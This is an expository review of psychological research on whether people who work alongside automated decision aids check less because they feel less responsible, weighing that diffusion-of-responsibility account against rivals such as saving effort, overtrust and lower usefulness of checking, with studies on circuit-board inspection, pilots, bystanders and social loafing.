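# Diffusion of responsibility to automated systems as a cause of overreliance

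## The claim and the terms it uses

People who work with an automated system often miss errors that they would have caught alone. Pilots do this with flight computers, and radiologists do it with software that reads mammograms. Psychologists have proposed several causes. One is that a person who shares a job with a machine may feel that the machine is partly responsible for the result, and so may take less care. The idea comes from research on human groups, where people tend to feel less responsible when others share the task. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

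In a simple case from factory quality control, an inspector checks circuit boards after a robot has scanned them and put a red mark around each defect it found. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, simulated this job with 42 students. One group inspected boards after the robot, and the other inspected the same boards alone, without marks. The robot marked every defect for most of the session, then missed five. On average, students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five, and students who worked alone found 4.2.

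The cause of the gap is less clear, because several explanations would produce the same figure of 3.3. The students in the robot group may have felt that the boards were no longer wholly their job. They may simply have trusted the robot, which by then had marked 72 defects without a miss. They may have decided that a careful search was no longer worth the effort, or looked mainly where the red marks drew their eyes.

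### Relying on an aid, and relying too much

A decision aid is an automated system that alerts, recommends or pre-sorts while a person keeps the final decision or the duty to monitor. The robot in the circuit-board task is one, because the inspector can add and remove marks. Employers and regulators often deliberately keep a person in this role. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't blame me* that human oversight of AI is there to reduce risks and "to ensure responsibility in case something goes wrong". Overseers then get automated help too, which may recommend a decision, raise an alert or block certain actions. A system that blocks actions is a borderline case, because it removes some of the person's choice.

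Overreliance means following or trusting an aid in cases where checking it would have given a better result. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, calls this misuse, and calls the opposite fault, neglecting an aid that would have helped, disuse. Participants looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, saw an aid's answer and then gave their own. The report measured misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid had erred (0.27), and disuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid was right (0.13). The misuse figure probably includes some errors unrelated to reliance, because a photograph that the aid gets wrong may also be hard for a person working without it. Separating these errors from those caused by reliance requires a comparison with people who work without the aid.

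A single case of overreliance also doesn't prove carelessness. If an aid is nearly always right and checking is slow, someone who skips most checks will occasionally miss a defect but may still do better work overall.

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied pilots in work with NASA, coined the term in 1996 for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. Two years later, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, applied the term to the errors that result from this shortcut. Both definitions are awkward because they include one explanation, the shortcut, in the meaning of the term for what needs explaining. Policy writers use the term more loosely. *AI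 Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to over-reliance on AI systems in general and links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

The errors come in two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as the students did when they missed an unmarked defect. A commission error is following the aid's wrong instruction or recommendation although other information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka counts an error as commission whether the person never checked the other information or checked it and followed the aid anyway.

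People can make commission errors that contradict what they believe they do, as a flight-simulator study shows. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded pilots before the flight that they had five other indicators of an engine fire to consult. During the flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

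Checking means comparing the aid's output, or the lack of it, with other available information. The diffusion proposal is a claim about checking, but some overreliance happens after a person has checked. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the aid without consulting easily available evidence. In the strong form, they know of contrary evidence and follow the aid anyway. Feeling less responsible could explain why a pilot never looks at the gauges. It explains less well why a pilot would read the gauges, see that they contradict the computer and still follow the computer. That pilot seems to be deferring to the computer as more reliable, or doubting their own reading.

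### The proposal as a chain

Mosier and Skitka proposed the diffusion hypothesis in *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids*, the 1996 book chapter that introduced automation bias. It was one of three hypotheses about why people use automation badly. As Dzindolet and colleagues present the reasoning, when people make something together, responsibility for the product spreads across the group. Several researchers had described a person and a computer as a two-member team. If that description holds, the person "may feel less responsible for the outcome" than when working without the machine, and may be less motivated to put in effort. The cautious wording is appropriate because an analogy with human groups gives researchers a hypothesis to test but doesn't establish that people treat machines the same way.

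The proposal has three steps: a person is given an aid for a task, feels less responsible, and therefore checks less. Any one of these steps can fail to occur even when the other two do.

The proposal applies only if a worker regards the aid as a partner in the task. A worker who thinks of an alarm as a tool, like a ruler, has no partner to share responsibility with. Another worker may think of the aid as a full partner and still feel wholly responsible, perhaps because only the worker can lose a job. A worker who does feel less responsible may keep checking as before, out of habit or because the procedure requires a signature at every step. Checking can also decline for some other reason while the worker feels as responsible as before.

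Each link in the claim needs its own evidence. To find out whether people regard an aid as a partner, researchers have to ask them or vary how the aid is introduced. To find out whether felt responsibility falls, they need ratings from people who do the same task with and without the aid. Cymek and colleagues had students rate a single statement, "I felt responsible for the task", on a seven-point scale.

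The hardest step to establish is that feeling less responsible leads people to check less. Researchers have to measure both felt responsibility and checking in the same people, and even then the order is uncertain, because someone who skipped the checks may afterwards play down how much of the job was theirs. Experiments that change felt responsibility and then record how much people check would give better evidence. The full pattern, in which an aid reduces checking by reducing felt responsibility, is an example of mediation, where one factor affects an outcome by changing a third factor.

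Popular accounts often cover only part of the causal claim. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* points to growing evidence that AI diminishes users' sense of responsibility for the decisions they make with it. Even if it always does, those users may not check the AI's output any less.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey restated the proposal in their 2010 review of complacency and bias in the use of automation, and many later writers know it from there. They wrote that sharing a monitoring task with an aid may have the same psychological effects as sharing it with another person, including social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Writers disagree on how loafing and diffusion relate. Dzindolet and colleagues treat loafing as a result of diffused responsibility, while Aviation Today's summary of an article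 by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick lists the two as separate causes. There is some reason to separate them, because diffusion concerns how responsible a person feels, and a person might put in less effort for reasons unrelated to responsibility.

Three rival causes appear beside diffusion in this literature:

- Saving mental effort: people prefer shortcuts, and the aid's answer is a ready-made one.
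- Belief in the aid's superior ability: people follow the aid because they think it is more reliable than they are.
- Poor attention: people have their eyes or minds elsewhere and do not take in the information that contradicts the aid.

None of the three requires any change in how responsible the person feels, but in practice they are hard to distinguish from diffusion. In their framework, Dzindolet and colleagues expect an operator who rates the aid highly to trust it more and also to feel that their own effort is dispensable. A finding that people rely more on better aids would therefore be consistent with several causes. Diffusion has also not become the favoured explanation. When Jovchevski and colleagues sorted the explanations of automation bias in 2026, they used two main headings, mental economy and overtrust, and gave diffusion no heading of its own.

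### Felt responsibility, blame, accountability and liability

Research on automation has to distinguish several meanings of "responsibility". Felt responsibility is how responsible a person feels for an outcome, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Blame is the responsibility that other people assign to someone after a bad outcome. Accountability is a person's expectation that they will have to justify their decisions or performance to someone else. Legal liability is the duty to answer for a harm in law, often by paying compensation.

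Suppose a robot passes a faulty circuit board, an inspector passes it too, and the board later starts a fire in a customer's kitchen. The inspector feels little responsibility because the robot had cleared the board. Colleagues blame the inspector anyway, since the inspector's initials are on the sheet, and the manufacturer pays the damages. Before the fire, nobody at the plant had ever asked an inspector to explain a decision, so there was almost no accountability.

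The middle step in the causal chain is the inspector's feeling of responsibility, not blame. Onlookers assign blame after the checking is over, so it can affect the checking only through the inspector's expectation of it. A person can also feel little responsibility and still receive much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who, as AIhub explains it, absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. A person can be in that position while feeling that the machine was in charge.

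People can be held less accountable for an action without feeling less responsible for it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their own moral responsibility by having a technology take an action, so that others do not demand an explanation from them if it turns out badly. A manager who does this on purpose may still know that they are responsible.

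A study of airline pilots also found a difference between being held accountable and feeling responsible. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable as part of the experiment, which had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The pilots called this feeling accountability, but it is closer to felt responsibility. The comparison was post hoc, and it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel answerable and check their instruments.

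When people share responsibility in a group, each can at least in principle answer for part of it, but an automated system cannot, as *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out. It is often difficult to show that its developers or the institution using it should answer instead. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A person who feels less responsible because of a machine may have given up a share of responsibility that nobody else has taken on.

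### Sharing responsibility and handing it over

In diffusion, a person feels less responsible because another agent shares the task or decision. For example, an inspector might think "the robot and I both look at these." In displacement, the person hands responsibility over to someone or something that appears to be in charge, as when an inspector thinks "the robot decides and I press the button."

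Writers on automation often don't distinguish diffusion from displacement. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that a computer becomes another member of the group, so people can offload responsibility onto it as they do onto colleagues, which is close to diffusion. Cummings also quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's warning that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control", which describes displacement. But Cummings is mainly worried about a "moral buffer", the distance that an interface puts between people and the harm they do, for instance when they fire a missile from a thousand miles away. An inspector who skims a circuit board need not be distancing themselves from a harm in this way.

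Displacement depends on seeing the machine as an authority, which makes it similar to the rival explanation that people follow an aid because they think it knows better. Diffusion requires only a partner, which can be an equal. A drop in how responsible people rate themselves is consistent with both, so researchers who want to tell them apart also need to ask how much responsibility people give the machine and who they think made the decision.

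Questionnaires have not always distinguished between sharing work with an automated aid and leaving it to the aid entirely. Skitka asked participants whether an automated monitoring aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility for gauge events", and labelled the answers diffusion of responsibility. Participants could agree with that statement whether they felt that the aid was sharing the work or had left the gauges to it entirely.

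## Why a machine partner might reduce human effort

The idea that people take less care when working with a machine draws on two lines of research on human groups. The first began with studies of bystanders at an emergency and introduced the term "diffusion of responsibility". The second, which introduced the term "social loafing", began with studies of how hard people pulled on ropes or shouted in groups. The classic experiment in each line did not measure how responsible participants felt.

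### Bystanders and shouting students

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students alone in rooms for what seemed to be a group discussion over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. During the discussion, one recorded speaker, a man who had said he was prone to seizures, began to choke and beg for help. Of the students who believed only they could hear him, 85% went to report the seizure before his voice cut off, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person could hear him and 31% of those who believed four others could.

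Darley and Latané offered three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present. Bystanders share the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping. Each may also assume that someone else is already helping, which would make their own help redundant. Only the shared responsibility is diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense. The experiment could not separate it from the other two reasons, because the intercom kept each student from knowing what the others were doing.

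Darley and Latané wrote that the presence of others reduced feelings of personal responsibility, but they inferred this from the slower helping and reported no ratings of felt responsibility. On a checklist afterwards, students reported similar thoughts whatever the size of their group, and those in the larger groups said the other listeners had not affected what they did. These answers don't support the diffusion account, but they don't refute it either, because people are often poor judges of their own reasons.

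In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) asked male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could, alone and in groups. Pairs produced 71% as much sound pressure per person as people on their own, groups of four produced 51%, and groups of six 40%. Some of this loss occurred because sound waves partly cancel each other and people don't shout in perfect time. To isolate the effect of effort, the researchers ran a second experiment in which students wore blindfolds and headphones and, on some trials, shouted alone while believing that others were shouting with them. When students believed they had one partner, they shouted at an average of 82% of their solo intensity, and when they believed they had five, at 74%. The researchers concluded that about half of the groups' loss came from reduced effort.

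The researchers considered three explanations for the reduced effort. People may suspect the others of slacking and hold back to keep things fair. They may aim for a noise that is just loud enough, although the researchers thought this unlikely because they had repeatedly told the students to shout as loud as they could. Or the link between effort and reward may weaken. If nobody can tell who made which part of the noise, each member of a group of *n* gets only 1/*n* of the credit for any extra effort. The researchers did not include a loss of felt responsibility among these explanations.

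Diffusion is thus a proposed cause, while loafing is an effect that may have several causes. The tasks also differ in whether one person's action is enough. One report was enough to get help for the man on the intercom, so each extra bystander made it less necessary for the others to act. In a shouting group, a sixth person still adds to the noise. Checking behind an automated aid is more like the emergency, since one mark is enough to take a defective circuit board off the line.

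Later studies did ask group members about responsibility. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco (2002), in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, describe a 1981 series of loafing experiments in which participants reported feeling less responsible in a group than alone. These participants also overestimated how hard they had worked. Effort and felt responsibility can therefore fall together, but working in a group lowered both, so the experiments don't show whether either caused the other.

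Forsyth and colleagues put 122 students into groups of two to eight, gave each group a test, and told it that it had done well or badly. Members then divided 100 points of responsibility among everyone in the group. The share that people gave themselves fell in proportion to group size. Some fall was almost inevitable, though, because larger groups had to divide the same 100 points among more people. Someone can also claim a small share and still feel fully responsible, as two parents may each feel about their child.

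### When effort seems worthwhile

In 1993 Steven Karau and Kipling Williams published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 78 studies of social loafing. They found loafing across many tasks and kinds of participants, though the effect was usually moderate.

They proposed the collective effort model to explain when it happens. According to the model, people work hard in a group only to the extent that they expect the work to bring about something they value. They have to believe that trying harder will improve their performance, that their performance will change the outcome, and that the outcome matters to them. These beliefs combine roughly by multiplication, so motivation collapses when any one of them is close to zero. For example, a nurse who calculates drug doses accurately and cares a great deal about the patient still has little reason to recalculate a dose if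 the pharmacist's figure is certain to be right.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, draws on the meta-analysis and related experiments for the conditions that encourage loafing. People loaf more when:

- nobody can identify or evaluate what each person contributed
- the task matters little to them
- they expect their partner to do well
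- their own work duplicates somebody else's
- the task is easy.

The opposite conditions reduce loafing. In one experiment, members of nine-person groups thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob. With the harder object, people probably felt the group needed their ideas. Someone who thinks a partner is doing badly may even work harder than they would alone, which psychologists call social compensation.

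Most of these conditions change what a person's effort can achieve or who will notice it, and none is a direct measure of felt responsibility. Felt responsibility could still fit into the model through how much a person values the outcome, since someone who feels responsible for a mistake presumably minds it more.

### From human groups to automated aids

Dzindolet and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people working with computers. They used the psychologist James Shepperd's expectancy-value theory, which closely resembles the collective effort model and in which motivation also depends on three factors.

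In their version, an aid reduces effort mainly by making the person feel dispensable. Operators compare the aid's reliability with their own, and if the aid seems better, they see less need to work. This can happen before the aid has done anything. The researchers told two groups of students that their partner was not perfect, then asked them to predict how many errors it would make over 200 photographs. Students expected about 14 errors from an automated aid and about 46 from another student.

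Other duties, tiredness, boredom and the trouble of switching to manual control also make checking an automated system more burdensome, so people put less effort into it. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on automation only when they had two other manual tasks. Rewards for success and penalties for failure increase effort. The researchers suspected that overreliance might disappear in combat, where a mistake can kill, and that soldiers would be more likely to neglect useful aids. Some Gulf War veterans had said in interviews that they turned their automated systems off.

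Dzindolet and colleagues argue that anonymity, a feature of the shouting experiments, matters little in a human–computer pair because it is usually clear who did what. They instead explain how hard people work by dispensability, cost and importance. Although this part of their framework is headed "Diffusion of Responsibility", their detailed account of effort does not include felt responsibility, so researchers could confirm every link in it without learning whether anyone had felt less responsible.

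Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the newer term "algorithmic loafing" for when people who are reluctant to analyze a machine's recommendations follow them mindlessly. A person could loaf in this sense, too, while feeling entirely responsible for the result.

### An illustration with 1,000 circuit boards

Effort could fall without any change in responsibility, because an inspector's check makes a difference less often when a machine has already checked. In a hypothetical example, an inspector receives 1,000 circuit boards, 100 of them defective. Working alone, the inspector can make a difference on 100 boards, or 10%. If an aid goes first, catches 94% of the defects and never marks a good board by mistake, the inspector can make a difference on only six boards, or 0.6%. (The robot in the circuit-board study by Cymek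 and colleagues caught 94.8% of defects.)

Suppose also that the inspector never misses a defect on a board they check, that they value the effort of checking a board at 10 cents, and that stopping a defective board is worth $5 to them. Without the aid, an average check is worth 10% of $5, or 50 cents, well above its cost. With the aid, it is worth 0.6% of $5, or 3 cents. The inspector then has good reason to stop checking most boards, even though they care about a defective board as much as before.

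A loss of responsibility would instead lower the value the inspector places on a catch. If the inspector felt half as responsible and valued a catch at $2.50, an average check at the original defect rate would still be worth 25 cents, so checking would still be worthwhile. In this example, the inspector stops checking when checks become less useful, but wouldn't stop if only responsibility were halved. Other invented numbers would give other results, but the calculation shows that an accurate aid can produce a very large drop in effort even without any loss of responsibility. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's formal model of human effort alongside an AI builds on a similar trade-off.

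Whether the inspector's decision counts as overreliance depends on what a missed defect costs. At 0.6%, checking is worthwhile once a catch is worth more than about $16.67. If a faulty board can start a kitchen fire, a catch is worth far more than that, and skipping the check is not justified. But the inspector spends the time and attention on checking, while the customer bears most of the damage from a fire. Saving effort may therefore make sense for the inspector even when it means checking much less than the customer would want.

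Cymek describes a well-known finding from visual search called the low-prevalence effect, which is that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. An aid that removes most of the defects leaves its human partner searching for rare targets. Some missed defects could therefore reflect the difficulty of this search, even if the inspector has lost no motivation.

### How a machine differs from a human partner

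A human colleague may notice that someone is slacking, resent it and complain to the manager. A machine can't resent slacking, and most automated aids don't evaluate the person who works with them. Since people loaf more when nobody evaluates them, we would expect them to loaf more when their partner is a machine.

There is little direct evidence. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which participants packed coloured cotton balls into gift bags, alone and with either a human or a robot. The researchers expected the most loafing beside the robot, for the reason just given, but found no difference in how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made. Participants who worked with the robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend. The prediction also depends on the workplace, because software can record which images a radiologist opened and for how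 long. A radiologist whose manager reads those records is evaluated more closely than one who works beside a friendly colleague.

Concerns about fairness could make people loaf either more or less with a machine partner than with a human one. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues review, students chose whether their own answers or their partner's would determine how many cafeteria coupons they earned. Among students with a human partner, 24 (44%) explained a choice to rely on themselves by saying that they ought to earn the reward through their own work, compared with nine (17%) of those with an automated partner. People may thus have fewer qualms about benefiting from a machine's work, which again predicts more loafing. However, one suggested cause of loafing in human groups is the suspicion that others are slacking. People have no reason to suspect this of a machine, so this cause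 of loafing should be weaker.

People's high expectations of machines should also lead to more loafing, at least until they see the machine make mistakes. A worker who expects 14 errors from a partner has less reason to check than one who expects 46. Darley and Latané tested an especially competent partner by telling five students that the other bystander was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five still reported the seizure in time. Five people are too few to support a conclusion. Fetching help also takes no medical skill, so a partner's competence may matter more in a task like reading mammograms.

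The remaining difference is that a worker who regards a robot as mere equipment has no partner to share responsibility with. Responsibility should therefore diffuse less beside a machine than beside a colleague, unless the worker thinks of the manufacturer or the employer as the other party. Machines may well encourage more loafing than people do, but the reasons for expecting this are weak evaluation, fewer qualms and high accuracy rather than diffusion of responsibility.

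### Double checks by two people

The closest human parallel to checking items after an automated aid is a double check, in which two people inspect the same items one after the other. Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey studied this in 2022 with a simulated chemical plant. Participants handled three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemical products. Some checked the products alone, some were the first checker in a team of two, and some were the second.

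In one experiment, people in second position did not see their partner's verdicts, and people in both positions worked without loafing. In the other, people in second position did see the verdicts, which came from a partner who made almost no errors. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary, these participants checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the task for which they alone were responsible. People in first position did not reduce their effort.

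This pattern is better explained by people seeing less use in checking than by their feeling less responsible. Participants in the blinded experiment also shared the job with a partner, so if sharing were enough to lower effort, they should have checked less too. Effort fell only when people could see that their partner was nearly always right. This argument isn't conclusive, though, because seeing a colleague's verdict on every product may also make people more aware that they share the duty.

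Cymek repeated both arrangements with a single task, a search for the letter E in noisy images made to resemble mammograms. In the blinded experiment, the final sample of 60 participants inspected between 87% and 90% of the image area on average, whether they worked alone or went first or second in a team. The teams knew that only their combined result would count, which should have encouraged both diffusion and loafing, but people in teams worked as hard as people alone. Two team members together found 6.4 of every nine targets, against 3.6 for one person. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so it may have missed a small amount of loafing. The questionnaire covered effort but not responsibility.

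People who inspected second and could see the marks from the first inspection spent significantly less time on the images than people who inspected first. They found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms, so the reduced effort did not obviously make their work worse. The teams still found more targets than people working alone.

Cymek's review describes an earlier experiment on checking documents in which effort also depended on the partner's quality. People who checked second spent less time and missed more errors when the first person was highly reliable, but not when the first person was less reliable. Both kinds of partner shared the task, so sharing alone doesn't explain the difference. The diffusion account needs the added assumption that people hand more responsibility to a better partner. That may be true, but it makes the account hard to distinguish from one based on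 usefulness.

How much effort people make doesn't depend only on how useful it is to the team. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored an automated system together, without expecting feedback on their individual performance, made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who monitored it alone. The loss disappeared when people working together expected individual feedback. Expecting feedback doesn't make a cross-check more useful to the team, so people most likely tried harder because they expected someone to evaluate them.

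### Telling lost responsibility from lost usefulness

A good aid both shares the job and leaves less to find, so simply comparing people with and without one can't separate the two explanations. A better comparison would give both groups equally little to find. One inspector would check boards behind an aid that had left 0.6% of them defective and unmarked. Another would work alone on a batch that they knew was only 0.6% defective. If having less to find fully explains the drop in effort, both should check the same amount. If the inspector with the aid checks less, something about having a partner also reduces effort.

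Researchers could also change only the description of the aid, keeping its accuracy the same. They would tell some participants that the aid is a partner that shares the duty to find defects, and others that it is an instrument and the duty is theirs alone. If the partner group rated themselves less responsible and checked less, that would support the diffusion explanation. The researchers would also need to ask participants how many errors they expected from the aid, because "partner" may suggest a more capable machine than "instrument" does.

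An experiment could test the other explanation, that people check less because their checking is less useful, by varying the aid's accuracy while keeping its description the same. If people checked much less behind an aid that catches 94% of defects than behind one that catches 60%, but both groups felt equally responsible, the loss of usefulness would explain the difference. If responsibility ratings fell along with checking, the result would be ambiguous, because people may feel less responsible for a job when they have less to do.

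The most telling result might come from people who know that their aid catches only one defect in a hundred. Their own checks matter nearly as much as they would without it. If they still check less because the aid officially shares the job, the small loss in the usefulness of their checks is unlikely to be the reason.

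## Experiments on effort and missed errors with a machine partner

Some experiments test for loafing with a machine by giving some people an automated partner and others none, then comparing how hard they work and what they miss. Others give everyone an aid and vary how good it is or how many people watch it. Most of these studies measured effort more carefully than responsibility.

### The robot that missed five defects

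Cymek and colleagues designed their circuit-board experiment to record effort directly. All 42 students inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects in each block. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board the student looked at and for how long.

The researchers also tried to make the robot seem like a partner. Students in the robot group had signed up for a study of human–robot collaboration. They first watched an industrial arm called Panda move over trays of boards with a camera, and they could hear it behind a partition as they worked. Panda did not actually inspect the boards, and the researchers supplied its red marks. They asked these students to find any defects Panda had missed and to remove any wrong marks. Students in the other group saw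 the same demonstration but believed Panda was inspecting a different set of boards.

Students working alone found an average of 85% of the five defects that the robot, Panda, left unmarked in the last block, while students working with the robot found 66%. Scores also varied more in the robot group (a standard deviation of 1.59 defects, against 0.92), so its lower average probably reflects a mix of students who missed most of the five and students who missed few or none.

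The measures of effort showed no such gap. In every block, both groups uncovered an average of between 87.5% and 92% of the image area. Both groups also sped up, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two. On the questionnaire afterwards, both groups reported working hard and feeling responsible for the task, and none of the four ratings differed significantly between them. The researchers left the last block, where students missed the five defects, out of their statistical tests of area and time, but average search times in that block were also similar.

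This is weak evidence against the diffusion proposal. People with a robot missed more defects and did not report feeling less responsible, but the study measured responsibility with a single statement, which students rated once after about 90 minutes of work. A student in the robot group could agree with "I felt responsible for the task" while thinking only of the double check, the part of the job assigned to them. The researchers had also chosen a sample size that could reliably detect only large differences between the groups, so they could easily have missed a modest drop in felt responsibility.

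The gap in missed defects is uncertain. The researchers report a *p*-value of .029, meaning that such a gap would rarely occur if the robot made no difference. Their test statistic (*Z* = −1.83) gives a value that low only in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted that the robot group would do worse and had registered the study in advance. A two-sided test would give about .07, above the usual threshold of .05.

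If the gap is real, attention may explain it better than responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the square over the boards but took in less of what it showed. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information that would have exposed an error, missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information had been. This inattention could be a form of loafing, if people were saving mental effort, or it could be involuntary, after three blocks in which every defect had come with a red mark.

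Another possible explanation is that students in the robot group were worse at spotting defects because they had less practice. By the last block, students working alone had spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while the robot group had had no unmarked defects to find in those blocks.

In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Linda Onnasch, one of the researchers, argued that motivation falls much further in long, routine factory shifts with little monitoring or feedback than in the laboratory. That is plausible, because students in a laboratory know that someone will analyse their work. But the experiment didn't show that their motivation had fallen.

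### Gift bags and car reviews

Onnasch had already looked for loafing with robots in the gift-bag experiment, published with Panayotidis in 2020 as *Social Loafing with Robots*. Each participant packed bags alongside a partner twice, once working separately and once putting their bags in a shared box. Sharing a box with the robot did not lower people's output. They reported making less effort when they shared, but this was only a trend. Each trial lasted six minutes, which left little time for anyone to slacken, and Onnasch and Panayotidis thought their measures might not have been sensitive enough.

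Participants also rated the robot's performance as worse than the human partner's. If people reduce their effort because a good partner makes it unnecessary, they should have worked harder with the robot. Their lower reported effort is therefore better explained by weak evaluation, or by feeling less responsible, than by a sense that their effort was unnecessary. But the difference was only a trend in self-reports, and output did not change, so it is weak support for any explanation.

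Stieglitz, Mirbabaie and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations*, found a strong link between loafing and responsibility, but measured both by questionnaire. They asked 102 people to imagine choosing a company's new fleet of small cars. Participants read test reports on five models and decided whether to recommend each one. They could consult a chatbot called ConsultantBot, whose opinions came from a real person and were sometimes wrong. On average, participants spent about a minute with the chatbot and sent it about six queries per car.

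Participants then rated their own loafing and assigned responsibility on a five-point scale from "I was fully responsible" to "the VA [virtual assistant] was fully responsible." The two ratings correlated at 0.71, so people who reported more loafing also tended to assign more responsibility to the assistant.

This doesn't show that the chatbot caused anyone to loaf, because nobody did the task without it. The loafing scale is also a doubtful measure of effort. Two of its six items were about whether people had skimmed the reports or read them fully, but others were about whether the chatbot had made the task quicker or easier, which someone could agree with after reading every word. The responsibility ratings could also be a result of relying on the chatbot rather than a cause, since a participant who had copied its verdict might reasonably report that the chatbot was responsible for it.

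Stieglitz and colleagues, who did not treat loafing as necessarily bad, coined the term "smart loafing" for reducing effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. Their study can't show whether the loafing was smart, because they did not analyse how good the recommendations were.

### Two people watching one aid

In the second study of the NASA report, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would help catch what an automated aid misses. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In a simulated flight, they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and responded to points on a map. The aid announced when something needed a response. It failed to announce six events, each an opportunity for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each an opportunity for a commission error.

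Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors out of six and 3.25 commission errors out of six, and pairs did not differ significantly from people working alone on either measure. Instructing people that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help either. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the normal instructions, but had no effect on omission errors.

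Two people monitoring independently should have missed far fewer events. A person who misses 1.85 events out of six misses each one about 31% of the time. If a second person misses events at the same rate, independently of the first, both miss the same event with a probability of 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.095. The pair would then miss about 0.57 of the six events on average.

This figure assumes that all the events were equally hard to notice. If all the misses were on the same three hard events, two independent monitors would both miss about 1.14, still well below 1.85. For a pair to miss 1.85 of the six events, two members watching equally and independently would each have to miss about 3.3. Either people in pairs watched much less carefully than people alone, or the members of a pair were not two equal monitors.

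The pilot and co-pilot clearly did not have equal roles, since only the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The experimenters told the co-pilot to help monitor the flight, but also assigned 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A co-pilot busy with arithmetic would have seen little of the screen. One who noticed a gauge in the red zone had to tell the pilot, who had to press the button before the gauge returned to normal, about ten seconds after the event began. If the co-pilot contributed nothing, the pair would score the same as a person alone, and Skitka found that pairs and individuals did score roughly the same.

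The members' mistakes may also have coincided because both were listening to the same aid. If each had learned to wait for its announcements, both would miss the events it failed to announce. Diffusion of responsibility is another possible explanation, since the experimenters had told both people that they were responsible for monitoring. The study can't separate these explanations. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that Skitka's team did not directly measure how much each person monitored.

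Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking effort in a simulated chemical plant. An automated system diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers, and 36 participants could check each diagnosis by opening the underlying data. Half of them believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that the experimenters would evaluate only the team's result. Out of 144 diagnoses, participants working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those who believed they had a partner fully checked 85, and the gap widened over the session.

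The combined checks of both partners in a team covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently of each other, they would have covered about 137.

The ratings in this experiment distinguish knowing that a duty is shared from feeling less bound by it. Participants rated the statement "I was solely responsible" for the monitoring task on a four-point scale. The median was 4 among people working alone and 1.5 among people with a partner, so they had understood the arrangement. But the groups did not differ significantly in how liable they felt or how motivated they were to do well, even though people with a partner checked about a quarter less. With 18 people in each group, the ratings could have missed a small difference. The partner was human, so the result applies to teams of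 people who watch automation rather than to automation as a teammate.

### A model in which better AI leads to less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua formally models how much effort a person makes when working with an AI. A recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. The AI gives the candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1. The AI's precision is *a*. The score carries no information when *a* = 1 and approaches a perfect guide as *a* grows.

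The recruiter can follow the score or investigate the candidate. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Investigating always leads to the right decision but reduces the payoff by *C*. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the score leaves enough doubt, meaning that the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

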